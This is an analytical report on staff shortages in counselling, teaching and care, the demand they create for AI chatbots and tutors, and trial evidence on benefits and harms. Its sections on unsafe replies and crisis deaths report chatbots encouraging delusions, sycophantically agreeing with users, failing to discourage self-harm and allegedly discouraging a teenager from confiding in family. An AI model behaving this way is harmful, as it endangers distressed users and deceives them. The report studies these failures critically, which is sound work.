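Official estimates are large, but they measure different things. The American figure in the table comes from the National Center at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The figure for teachers comes from a joint message by UNESCO and three other organisations, reported in Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026). Tageblatt's *Gesundheitspersonal altert* (2026) reports the World Health Organization's warning about health workers. The English figures come from the National Audit Office's 2023 report on mental health services and from Skills for Care, which collects data on the care workforce. The Japanese figure is a health ministry projection.

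| Service | Estimate | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, United States | 99,780 mental health counsellors and 99,840 psychologists too few in 2038 | December 2025 | Projected demand minus projected supply, in full-time posts |
| Mental health care, England | 1.2 million people waiting for community services | June 2022 | People already referred |
| Teaching, worldwide | 50 million more teachers by 2030 | October 2026 | Replacements for leavers plus new posts |
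| Health care, worldwide | 11.1 million workers too few by 2030 | September 2026 | Projected need minus projected supply |
| Adult social care, England | 111,000 vacant posts, or 7.0 per cent | Year to March 2025 | Posts that employers are trying to fill |
| Long-term care, Japan | 570,000 more workers in 2040 than in 2022 | July 2024 | Staff needed for the services that municipalities expect to provide |

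Vacancies and waiting lists are the closest measures of a shortage as economists define it, because the employer is already trying to hire or the patient has already asked for help. The vacancy rate in English care was about three times that of the wider economy. It had fallen from more than 10 per cent three years earlier, after heavy recruitment from abroad, but care had not become more productive over that time.

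Reported waiting times depend on what counts as the start of treatment. England's talking-therapy service, which treats anxiety and depression, aims for 75 per cent of people to start within six weeks. It regularly meets that target, but the first session counts as the start, and some people then wait months for the second. The National Audit Office also reported an estimate that 8 million people in England had mental health needs but no contact with NHS mental health services, so they do not appear on waiting lists.

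### When "need" overstates a shortage

The other estimates start from a level of service that experts think people should have. The 50 million teachers are a recruitment target, and about 58 per cent of them would replace people who leave, as happens in every profession. In UNESCO's 2023 breakdown, Europe and North America needed 4.8 million teachers by 2030, but only 310,000 of those were for new posts. The other 4.5 million would replace leavers, equivalent to about 4.5 per cent of the region's teachers each year, and newly qualified teachers will fill many of those places.

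Sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, needed 15 million teachers, 9.4 million for posts that didn't exist yet. A government has to create and fund such posts before anyone can apply. EdSurge's *The World's Classrooms Are Short 44 Million Teachers* (2025) describes a UNESCO report that treats lack of money to train and keep teachers as half of the problem.

UNESCO's figure is also a poor measure of progress. The number of recruits needed by 2030 fell from 69 million in 2016 to 44 million in 2023, partly because fewer years remained. The number needed per year rose from about 5 million to about 5.5 million. The 2026 total adds 6 million for pre-primary to the same 44 million for primary and secondary schools, so most of it is probably the old projection.

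Estimates of the shortage of health workers depend heavily on the benchmark. Público's *El mundo necesita 34,4 millones de sanitarios para alcanzar una cobertura universal* (2026) reports a study that puts the gap at 34.4 million workers for moderate universal coverage, three times the World Health Organization (WHO) figure. Africa is projected to be short of more than six million health professionals by 2035, according to Global Issues' *More health workers, stronger systems* (2026). Yet *Africa’s health workforce expands but …!*, an editorial in the Gambian newspaper The Point, observes that hundreds of thousands of trained health workers on the continent can't find jobs. Patients need these workers, but nobody has the money to employ them, so training more people would mainly add to the unemployed. African health ministers seem to have recognised this. In the WHO Regional Office for Africa's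 *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers* (2026), they promise to employ and retain the additional workers as well as educate them.

The American projections are more sophisticated but still rest on debatable assumptions. HRSA's *VIII. Behavioral Health Care Provider Model Components* (2024) explains that the model assumes current demand equals current supply plus a small allowance, then projects both forward. The share of Americans receiving counselling rose from 7.6 per cent in 2010 to 12.45 per cent in 2022, and HRSA extends that trend in a straight line to 2037. Much of the rise came after 2019, when the survey's method changed, and the agency that runs the survey warns against comparing the two periods. HRSA kept the later years because leaving them out would ignore a large recent increase in use. Without them, the trend is less steep and the projected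 shortage would be smaller.

Local data can reverse the result. Texas DSHS (2024), the state's health department, ran HRSA's model on Texan figures and projected a surplus of mental health counsellors, although it expected shortages of psychologists and social workers. Other indicators conflict on whether shortages are getting worse. The number of Americans in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals fell from 169 million in December 2023, according to HRSA's *Behavioral Health Workforce Brief 2023* (2023), to 137 million two years later. But in NRI's *BH Crisis Workforce Shortages, 2026* (2026), a survey of state mental health authorities, 11 states reported that staff shortages in crisis services had worsened since 2023. Both may be right, because crisis services have been expanding and need more staff.

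HRSA's higher scenarios add people who have a mental illness but receive no treatment, which raises the projected shortage of mental health counsellors in 2038 from 99,780 to 122,620, or to 203,690 if access to care also improves. HRSA cautions that untreated people may have milder needs on average. In a 2024 survey, 29.5 million American adults had a mental illness and received no treatment, but only 6.1 million of them felt they needed any. The 6.1 million are a better guide to how many would take up an appointment if they could get and afford one, since few people seek treatment they don't think they need. Some of the others surely do need help, because stigma keeps people from admitting it even to themselves.

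## How does a shortage create demand for AI?

A shortage lowers the standard that an AI service has to meet before somebody will choose it. Suppose a session with a counsellor is worth 150 to a client and costs 100, so the client gains 50. An AI session costs 5, so it has to be worth at least 55 to match that gain when the counsellor has a free appointment. If no counsellor is available, the client's alternative is no session at all, and the same AI session has to be worth only 5.

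### The buyer's choice

In general, a client will choose an AI session only if it is worth at least its price plus the net gain they would have had from a human session. This minimum is p + (V − P), where p is the price of the AI session, V is the worth of the human session and P is the human session's full cost to the client. V − P counts as zero if it is negative or if no human is available.

| What the client faces | Gain from the human session | Least the AI session must be worth |
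|---|---|---|
| Counsellor available at 100 | 50 | 55 |
| Counsellor available, insurer pays 80 and client pays 20 | 130 | 135 |
| Counsellor's price has risen to 130 | 20 | 25 |
| Counsellor available at 100, but the client dreads the session as much as paying another 40 | 10 | 15 |
| No counsellor available | 0 | 5 |

Cost disease on its own gradually lowers how good a chatbot must be before clients will use it, as sessions with a human counsellor become more expensive. A shortage lowers that standard at once. The drop is largest for insured clients, who would normally ignore a chatbot unless it was almost as good as a counsellor. Dread deters clients much as a price does, so a client who finds it painful to confide in a stranger may prefer the chatbot even when a counsellor nearby has appointments free.

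People can also use both a counsellor and an AI. Someone who sees a counsellor on Tuesdays usually can't call one at midnight on Saturday, and for that hour the AI again only needs to be worth 5. The model therefore predicts some chatbot use among people in treatment, even where there are no waiting lists.

Buyers weigh only the gains and losses that they know about and that fall on them. Suppose one AI session in 1,000 does harm equivalent to losing 40,000, which averages 40 a session. A client who expects relief worth 30 and doesn't know about the risk will pay 5 for the session, although it leaves people 15 worse off on average. If a counsellor had been available, the same client would have turned the chatbot down, because 30 is less than 55. The shortage exposes this client to the chatbot's risk by removing the alternative they would have chosen. Buyers also leave out harms they know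 about when those harms fall on somebody else, such as a relative whose secrets the client types in. When a school or an insurer is the buyer, most of the harm falls on other people.

Buyers may misjudge the benefit too. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-backed pilot in England found that many education technology firms make claims about their products, most of them "impossible to substantiate". A head teacher who knows exactly what such products cost still has to guess how much they would help.

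### Why people use chatbots for support

Some users describe the choice in the bottom row of the table. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Several had unreliable insurance, had faced waits of months or had stopped therapy because of the cost. One could not pay $200 for therapy and found even a reduced rate from BetterHelp, an online therapy company, too expensive. A chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. People who had moved for work or study had often lost their therapist and their friends at the same time.

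Yet most of the 18 had started with emails or coursework and drifted into personal matters, rather than looking for a substitute therapist. One noticed the shift only when a conversation upset them. Others had friends but didn't want to tire them with complaints. For most, the chatbot filled gaps around other support, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable. The sample was small and included only regular users, so it shows that cost and waiting lists motivate some people but not how common those motives are.

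For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who had mental health conditions and used chatbots for support. Their reasons included getting an immediate reply, freedom from judgement and control over how fast they disclosed things. The wish for an immediate reply is hard to interpret because it could come from months on a waiting list or simply from wanting an answer within seconds. The users considered chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts.

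A larger survey suggests that lack of access to professional care is not the main motive. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recent mental health problems. About half had had suicidal thoughts during that year. Most (71.3 per cent) were currently in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15.3 per cent had received no professional care in the past twelve months. Participants were asked why they had turned to AI and could choose several reasons.

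| Reason for turning to AI | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional help | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

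When respondents had to pick their most important reason, 49.0 per cent chose one about other people, such as being a burden, and 18.8 per cent chose a barrier to access. Some fears were practical. One respondent worried that nobody would look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease if disclosure led to a hospital admission.

These figures probably understate the role of shortage in the population at large. The questionnaire listed more reasons about other people than about access, which alone would tilt the totals away from access. Almost 95 per cent of respondents had received a mental health diagnosis at some point in their lives, so the sample includes hardly anyone who had never managed to reach a professional. Being in care also doesn't always include therapy. Just under half the sample was in therapy, and a person with a prescription but no therapist may well lack somebody to talk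 to. Still, using AI alongside treatment is clearly common. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 77 per cent had spoken with patients who used AI for added support, according to Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026).

The reason people try a chatbot may differ from the reason they keep using it. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied 395 users of Ash, an emotional-support chatbot. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes it. They coded what users wrote about their experience of therapy, or why they had never had any, and compared it with records of use. Cost came up in 24.3 per cent of the answers, shame or stigma in 18.8 per cent and difficulty with access in 17.5 per cent. Users who mentioned cost had 70 per cent more sessions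 than those who didn't, and users who mentioned access had 64 per cent more. Shame had no clear link with the number of sessions, but people who mentioned it rated Ash as more helpful. The results for cost and access fit the model fairly well, because a chatbot only ever has to be better than nothing for a person with no affordable alternative.

Park, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, found a result that is harder to reconcile with it. They asked 1,155 students and 651 other American adults to rate AI and human therapists on a scale from 0 to 100, and tested which beliefs predicted an intention to use each one regularly. Both groups considered AI cheaper and easier to reach, but people who believed this more strongly were no more likely to intend to use it. Among students, believing AI was affordable went with a slightly lower intention. Among the other adults,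 the strongest predictor was the belief that AI could give emotional support. A typical difference in that belief (one standard deviation) went with an intention about 11 points higher.

People who thought therapists were affordable were much more likely to plan to see one, but there was no reliable sign that people who found therapists expensive intended to use AI instead. This may be because most people already know chatbots are cheap, so that belief doesn't distinguish those who want to use one from those who don't. Few of the respondents may have been looking for help, too. In the model, the bar falls only for people who want a session and can't get one, and a general survey of intentions is a poor way to find them.

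### Insurers and employers

An insurer has less reason than a client to worry about a queue for counselling. In the earlier example, the insurer pays $80 of each $100 session. It pays nothing when a member can't find a counsellor, so a $5 chatbot session for that member adds to its expenses. It saves $75 only if the chatbot replaces a session that would otherwise have taken place. The insurer's interest in AI should therefore grow more with counsellors' fees than with the length of the queue, unless untreated members end up in hospital at its expense or a regulator penalises it for having too few counsellors.

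Employers who pay for staff counselling lose out when people wait for it, because unwell employees take sick leave or work badly. That gives employers a reason to offer an AI app during the wait. They are likely to judge the app by how many employees open it, since recovery is harder to measure and staff may not want their employer to know about it. An app that people enjoy could pass this test for years without helping them.

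### Universities

Daniel Greene, who studies information and technology at the University of Maryland, distinguishes the slow pressure on universities from their sudden enthusiasm for AI. In *What Does AI Do?*, an essay in the magazine of the American Association of University Professors, Greene argues that cost disease, made worse by cuts in state funding, explains why administrators have spent decades trying to do more with less. AI is the latest remedy, and online courses with mass enrolment were an earlier one. In 2012 the board of the University of Virginia tried to remove its president, Teresa Sullivan, partly because she doubted the financial case for such courses.

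Many universities found money for AI institutes, degrees and official chatbots in barely a year. Cost pressure has been building for sixty years, so it does little to explain such sudden spending. Greene attributes the spending to imitation. When money is tight and nobody knows what will work, university leaders copy prestigious rivals and large companies, which reassures politicians, local employers and donors. Investors add to the pressure. Universities borrow by issuing bonds, and Greene suggests that credit rating agencies may reward those that follow the leaders. University endowments also hold large stakes in the AI boom because AI companies make up so much of the stock market.

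The essay interprets events without testing that interpretation, and its author is an officer of a faculty union with a stake in the dispute. Timing alone doesn't prove imitation, because capable chatbots became public only in late 2022 and the buyer's-choice model also predicts a sudden rush when a cheap substitute first clears the bar. What universities bought is better evidence for Greene, because a new institute or degree costs money and needs staff, so it doesn't directly relieve a shortage of teachers. The model can also count prestige as a benefit to the buyer. If announcing an AI programme is worth 60 to a university's president, the programme clears even the bar of 55 without being worth anything to students.

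### Governments

Scotland's first minister, John Swinney (2025), openly cited shortage as a reason to use more technology in *National renewal and prevention*, a speech at a Glasgow hospital. He warned that the money for public services would not match demand "unless we ramp up our use of technology". The sources of strain he named included an ageing population, inflation and the difficulty of recruiting staff since Brexit. The technology he described was mostly for booking appointments, viewing test results, predicting risk and diagnosing illness earlier. Most of this is augmentation, and he gave at least as much weight to preventing problems before they need treatment.

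In its delivery plan for 2025 to 2028, *Digital strategy for Scotland*, the Scottish Government again cites tight budgets and rising demand, and hopes AI will free staff from repetitive tasks. NEN's *Targeting funding at frontline services* reports that the government also plans to shrink the public workforce by an average of 0.5 per cent a year until 2030, or about 2.5 per cent over five years, while protecting frontline services. The early products are modest. The first functions announced for a new public services app were weather and travel alerts, followed by digital proof of age, according to the Scottish Government's *Harnessing data and technology to revolutionise public services*.

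Hopes for AI can prolong a shortage by discouraging the training of new staff. *Will technology reduce the cost of delivering public services?*, a reply to Swinney from the think tank IPPR, cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals stop training radiologists. Scotland now has 25 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs. If it had followed that advice, the shortage would be worse and the case for AI would look stronger, even if the software had not improved. Only 6 per cent of NHS clinical directors in the UK report that AI tools have reduced the workload in radiology, while 37 per cent report that the tools have increased it.

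Ministers in England have justified AI tutoring by the price of human tutors. Their plan, announced in January 2026 in the UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, is based on evidence that one-to-one tutoring advances a pupil by about five months and that richer families are far more likely to get it. The problem is price more than shortage, because a family with money can find a tutor. But for a pupil whose parents can't afford one, the comparison is the same as in the bottom row of the table. Ministers promised that the tools would complement teachers, not replace them, and would be available to schools by the end of 2027.

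The programme is still at the research stage, and the government's page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, lists it as being in its "Discovery" phase. DSIT, the science and technology department, described the AI tutors already on sale as "limited in quantity, scope and evidence base" in its contract notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. It awarded eight identical contracts, which cover research and development but not supplying tools to schools. Google's was worth £360,000 including tax, so the eight cost about £2.9 million, or a little over £6 for each of the 450,000 pupils who might eventually benefit. Kenney (2026) reports in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* that Google then dropped out and PA Consulting took its place. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since dissolved the science department, leaving it unclear who would run the programme.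 Experts quoted in Chantler-Hicks (2026), *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, described the evidence on AI tutoring as "in its infancy", so a cautious start seems justified.

El Salvador set a national target from the outset. In December 2025 its government and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that they would bring xAI's chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. The announcement appealed to the shortage of teaching by promising personal tuition to children in remote areas as well as cities. But President Nayib Bukele also presented the agreement as a way for a small country to leap ahead of others, which is closer to the search for status that Greene describes. We can't tell from public statements which motive mattered more. England's example shows that a government can respond to unequal access without first committing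 every school.

### How much of the demand does shortage explain?

For individual users, the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives the most direct estimate. Between 31 and 60 per cent of respondents gave cost or delay as a reason for using AI, depending on how many gave both, and about 19 per cent gave barriers to access as their main reason. Only delay indicates a shortage in the strict sense, and 29 per cent mentioned it. These shares are probably higher among people who have never reached a professional, and lower among those who began having personal conversations with a chatbot while using it for work.

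Shortage is thus a substantial cause of demand but probably not the largest. Many people would keep using chatbots even if every waiting list disappeared, because chatbots are convenient and let them avoid burdening or confiding in another person. Judging by the records of Ash users, shortage seems to affect how heavily people use chatbots more than whether they use them at all, although people who mention cost may differ from other users in ways the records don't capture. Comparing chatbot use before and after waiting times fell would be a much better test, but no study here does this.

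There is no comparable figure for institutions. Rising costs and tight budgets give managers and ministers a constant reason to look for substitutes, and capable chatbots gave them something to buy. Imitation and investor enthusiasm explain why many of them acted at the same time and why some bought products that save no labour. Whatever their motives, ministers have good reason to talk about unmet need, because it makes a better public case for AI than prestige does.

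The low bar matters most for people who have nobody else. In the survey, 16.3 per cent of respondents, or about 33 people, used AI as their only support, and 70 per cent of those reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers could not tell whether these people had replaced other help with AI or had no other help to begin with. Either way, they have less to compare a chatbot with than other users do, and may be harmed more if it fails them.

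## How well do AI counsellors, tutors and care tools work, and what harm do they do?

Some AI counselling programs reduce symptoms of depression over a few weeks, at least compared with a waiting list. AI tutors can help or hurt learning, depending largely on whether they give pupils the answers. Care homes that use robots seem to provide better care, but they don't seem to have fewer staff. The evidence on harm is weaker in all three services, because most trials were small and short, and researchers usually excluded the people at greatest risk.

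### Counselling trials

The largest recent trial tested Kai, a chatbot that combines exercises from several kinds of therapy with open conversation. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli university students to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. They excluded students who had a severe psychiatric disorder or were already in therapy. Clinicians reviewed any signs of acute distress that software flagged in the conversations with Kai. The table shows average scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety (0 to 21) and depression (0 to 27), on which higher scores are worse.

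| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, before and after | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.5 → 8.7 |
| Depression, before and after | 7.6 → 6.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 | 7.9 → 8.9 |
| Students with clinical anxiety who fell below the threshold | 57% | 10% | 7% |

Kai users ended up about two points less anxious than the other students, but more than half of that gap arose because the others got worse. Normally even people on a waiting list improve a little, because people tend to join trials when they feel especially bad. The trial ran from April to October 2025, and Israel was at war for part of that time, which may explain the rise in anxiety. If so, Kai helped students through a crisis, and the benefit might be smaller in calmer times.

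Group therapy was also a weak comparison, because students who received it finished as anxious as those on the waiting list, despite attending an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. It did help with depression, and Kai's lead over it on that measure was too small to rule out chance after the team corrected for testing several outcomes. Neither treatment made a difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Three months later, Kai users were still less anxious than the other groups, though only 64 per cent of students were still answering the questionnaires.

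The same team reported almost identical results for 995 students in a second paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), mentions two related experiments, but the samples probably overlap, so it is safer to count the papers as one trial. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the researchers think such a tool probably works best alongside other treatment or as an early step.

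Results are less impressive when the comparison group also gets something to do. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 American adults either an AI app called Limbic Care or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both taught the same CBT exercises, which train people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. But anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the rate of adverse events didn't differ. The team, which includes employees of the company behind the app, had expected it to reduce symptoms more. An employer or insurer who chose between the two products by usage would have bought the app, even though its users improved no more on average than the workbook's.

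People who chose the app's guided sessions improved more than other users. But they were not randomly assigned to the sessions, and people who are already getting better may find the sessions easier to complete.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot designed for therapy works better than an ordinary one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app, ChatMind, with ChatGPT and with no treatment in a three-week pilot with 147 adults. Both chatbots lowered scores on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. Neither clearly changed anxiety, well-being or a second depression score, and neither chatbot did better than the other. In the ChatMind group, 39 per cent completed all nine sessions, compared with 62 per cent of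 the ChatGPT group.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, found instead that their specialised chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more over 28 days than ChatGPT, educational material or a waiting list did. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, randomly assigned 45 students to an AI coach for mindfulness skills, a general chatbot or a web page. Students with the coach kept to their practice in 71 per cent of weeks, compared with 53 per cent for the web page and 42 per cent for the general chatbot. The team says these findings do not establish a clinical benefit.

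*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled the results of such trials. Depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies with 1,301 people, but anxiety did not fall across eight studies with 1,161 people. Kai had its largest effect on anxiety symptoms, so either Kai differs from the chatbots in those studies or its trial took place in different circumstances. The depression results also varied a lot between studies, so their average is a poor guide to any particular product.

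### Therabot and the comparison with human therapists

The best-known figures come from the 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College by the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. The team measured symptoms again after eight weeks.

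Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among Therabot users with depression. That figure measures change since the start of the trial, and people on the waiting list also improved. After eight weeks, users had improved by 7.9 points on the depression scale and people on the waiting list by 4.2. The effect of Therabot was therefore 3.7 points, less than half of the improvement but still worthwhile. Therabot also greatly reduced anxiety and concern about weight compared with the waiting list, although everyone knew which group they were in and about a quarter of participants were receiving other treatment.

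Throughout the trial, staff read the chatbot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a bad reply. The 106 users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. At the same rate per user, a service with a million users would need about 260,000 interventions. Heinz concluded from the trial that no generative AI was "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he describes a chatbot that guides patients between sessions through exercises their therapist has set.

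Only one of these studies compared AI with individual human therapists. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), 227 people each had a session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model or a model with added software from Limbic, which analyses the conversation and directs the model's replies. Twenty-two clinicians rated anonymous transcripts and scored Limbic's system higher than the therapists, but participants rated the two about equally.

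A transcript can show whether a session followed good practice, but not whether the client got better, would have come back in week six or would have told the counsellor about a relapse. Limbic does have recovery data from 8,920 users outside the experiment. Of those with the most exposure to its software, 52 per cent recovered, compared with 33 per cent of those with less. But users determined their own exposure by how they used the app, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for guided sessions.

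### Tests of unsafe replies

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies to people in crisis without putting anyone at risk, by writing or replaying the client's side of a conversation. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models followed rules on which ten clinical guidelines agreed, such as not going along with delusions. Models expressed stigma towards people with some mental health conditions. They also replied badly to messages suggesting suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations or mania, for example by encouraging a delusion. The team blamed the models' tendency to agree with whatever a user says, and found that larger and newer models had the same faults.

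Several of the same researchers tested later models on real conversations. For Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots handed over their chat histories. The team replayed 589 excerpts to each model up to a message from the user, let the model write the next reply, and had another AI judge it. The results for some of the models were:

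| Source of the replies | Delusion-linked behaviour | Discouraging self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than the chatbots that the 18 people had used. But when the team ran GPT-4o again, it showed delusion-linked behaviour in about 50 per cent of replies, more than the older GPT-4 Turbo did. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely encouraged delusions, so a test that looked only for harmful statements would have rated it among the safest. However, it almost never discouraged users from harming themselves or others.

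When the team put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. People who rely on a chatbot for months build up such long histories, so a test with one message and one reply can miss this danger to them.

The team chose conversations in which something had gone wrong, so the percentages do not measure how often chatbots behave this way in general. This choice also makes the original chatbots look worse than the replacements. The AI judge agreed with human reviewers about 78 per cent of the time, enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones.

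Other tests rank the models differently. On *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, GPT-5.4 failed 58 per cent of prompts, the worst result of any model tested, and its successor GPT-5.5 failed 21.7 per cent. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3 per cent. In one failed exchange, GPT-5.5 reinforced a user's paranoid reading of ordinary household noises. On *K-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated conversations scored to match clinicians' judgement, the leading models consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker ones repeatedly failed to ask about it. A good result on one test therefore doesn't show a buyer that a model is safe for another group of users. The tests also score only the models' replies and don't measure how those replies affect people.

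### Crisis conversations and deaths

The best figures on how many people talk to a chatbot in a crisis come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The estimates depend on OpenAI's own detection software, which can miss veiled remarks and misread jokes or fiction.

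These numbers measure how many users need help, not how many the service has harmed, since any service with 800 million users will include many people who are suicidal for unrelated reasons. OpenAI also reported that its newest model at the time met the company's standards in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. It would be wrong to apply the remaining 9 per cent to the 1.2 million people, because the company chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

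Even clinicians can't reliably predict who will attempt suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, quotes a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The best predictor is a past attempt or past self-harm, and a chatbot usually has no information about either. A system that sends every user who seems at risk to a hotline will mostly alarm people who were not going to die by suicide. Some users avoid hotlines because they fear the police or forced admission to hospital, and a chatbot may harm them by ending the conversation.

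Families have sued AI companies over several deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a site for role-playing chatbots. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it along with similar cases from other families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

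A complaint sets out one side's case, and a settlement leaves the cause of death undecided. Chat logs can show what a system wrote, and the tests described above confirm that widely used models sometimes encourage delusions or fail to address suicidal remarks. It is much harder to show that a person would have survived if they had not used the chatbot, because many had been in distress before they used it. Lawsuits also cover only cases that ended badly. Moore and Grabb's team mention a survey of more than a thousand users of Replika, a companion app, some of whom said it had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. No one has data good enough to compare the number of people harmed with the number helped. The cases are strong evidence that serious failures occur, but they cannot show how often, or whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides.

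### Teaching

The clearest evidence of harm to learning comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils over four 90-minute maths lessons. After the teacher explained a topic, pupils practised with their books and notes alone, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a version that gave hints. The researchers had supplied the hint-giving version with the correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem. Pupils then sat an exam without any help.

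| | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, and they did not realise they had learned less. Their practice scores would have misled a teacher too. The hints prevented most of the damage, but the pupils who got them did no better in the exam than classmates with no AI, despite more than doubling their practice scores. Because the exam came right after practice, the experiment doesn't show whether the loss would have grown over a school year or whether pupils would have learned to use the chatbot more sensibly.

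Other trials found gains. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor, swapping the order for half of them. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had written the lessons and solutions that the tutor used, and the students were highly able and motivated. They were tested straight after each lesson, so how much they remembered by the end of term is unknown.

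In 2024, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone ran six weeks of after-school sessions in Nigeria, in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with a teacher in the room. Pupils who were offered the sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than pupils who were not, which is a large effect for six weeks. But the comparison group got no extra teaching, so the result combines the effects of the chatbot, the extra hours and the teacher. The trial therefore doesn't show how much the chatbot would add at a school that already has teachers to spare in the afternoon.

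Trials of AI tools for human tutors avoid that problem, because pupils in both groups have a tutor. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what an online tutor might say next, with 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren in 2024. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, judged by a short test at the end of a session. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the difference was 9 points. In their messages, tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, the same change that made the Turkish chatbot safer. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

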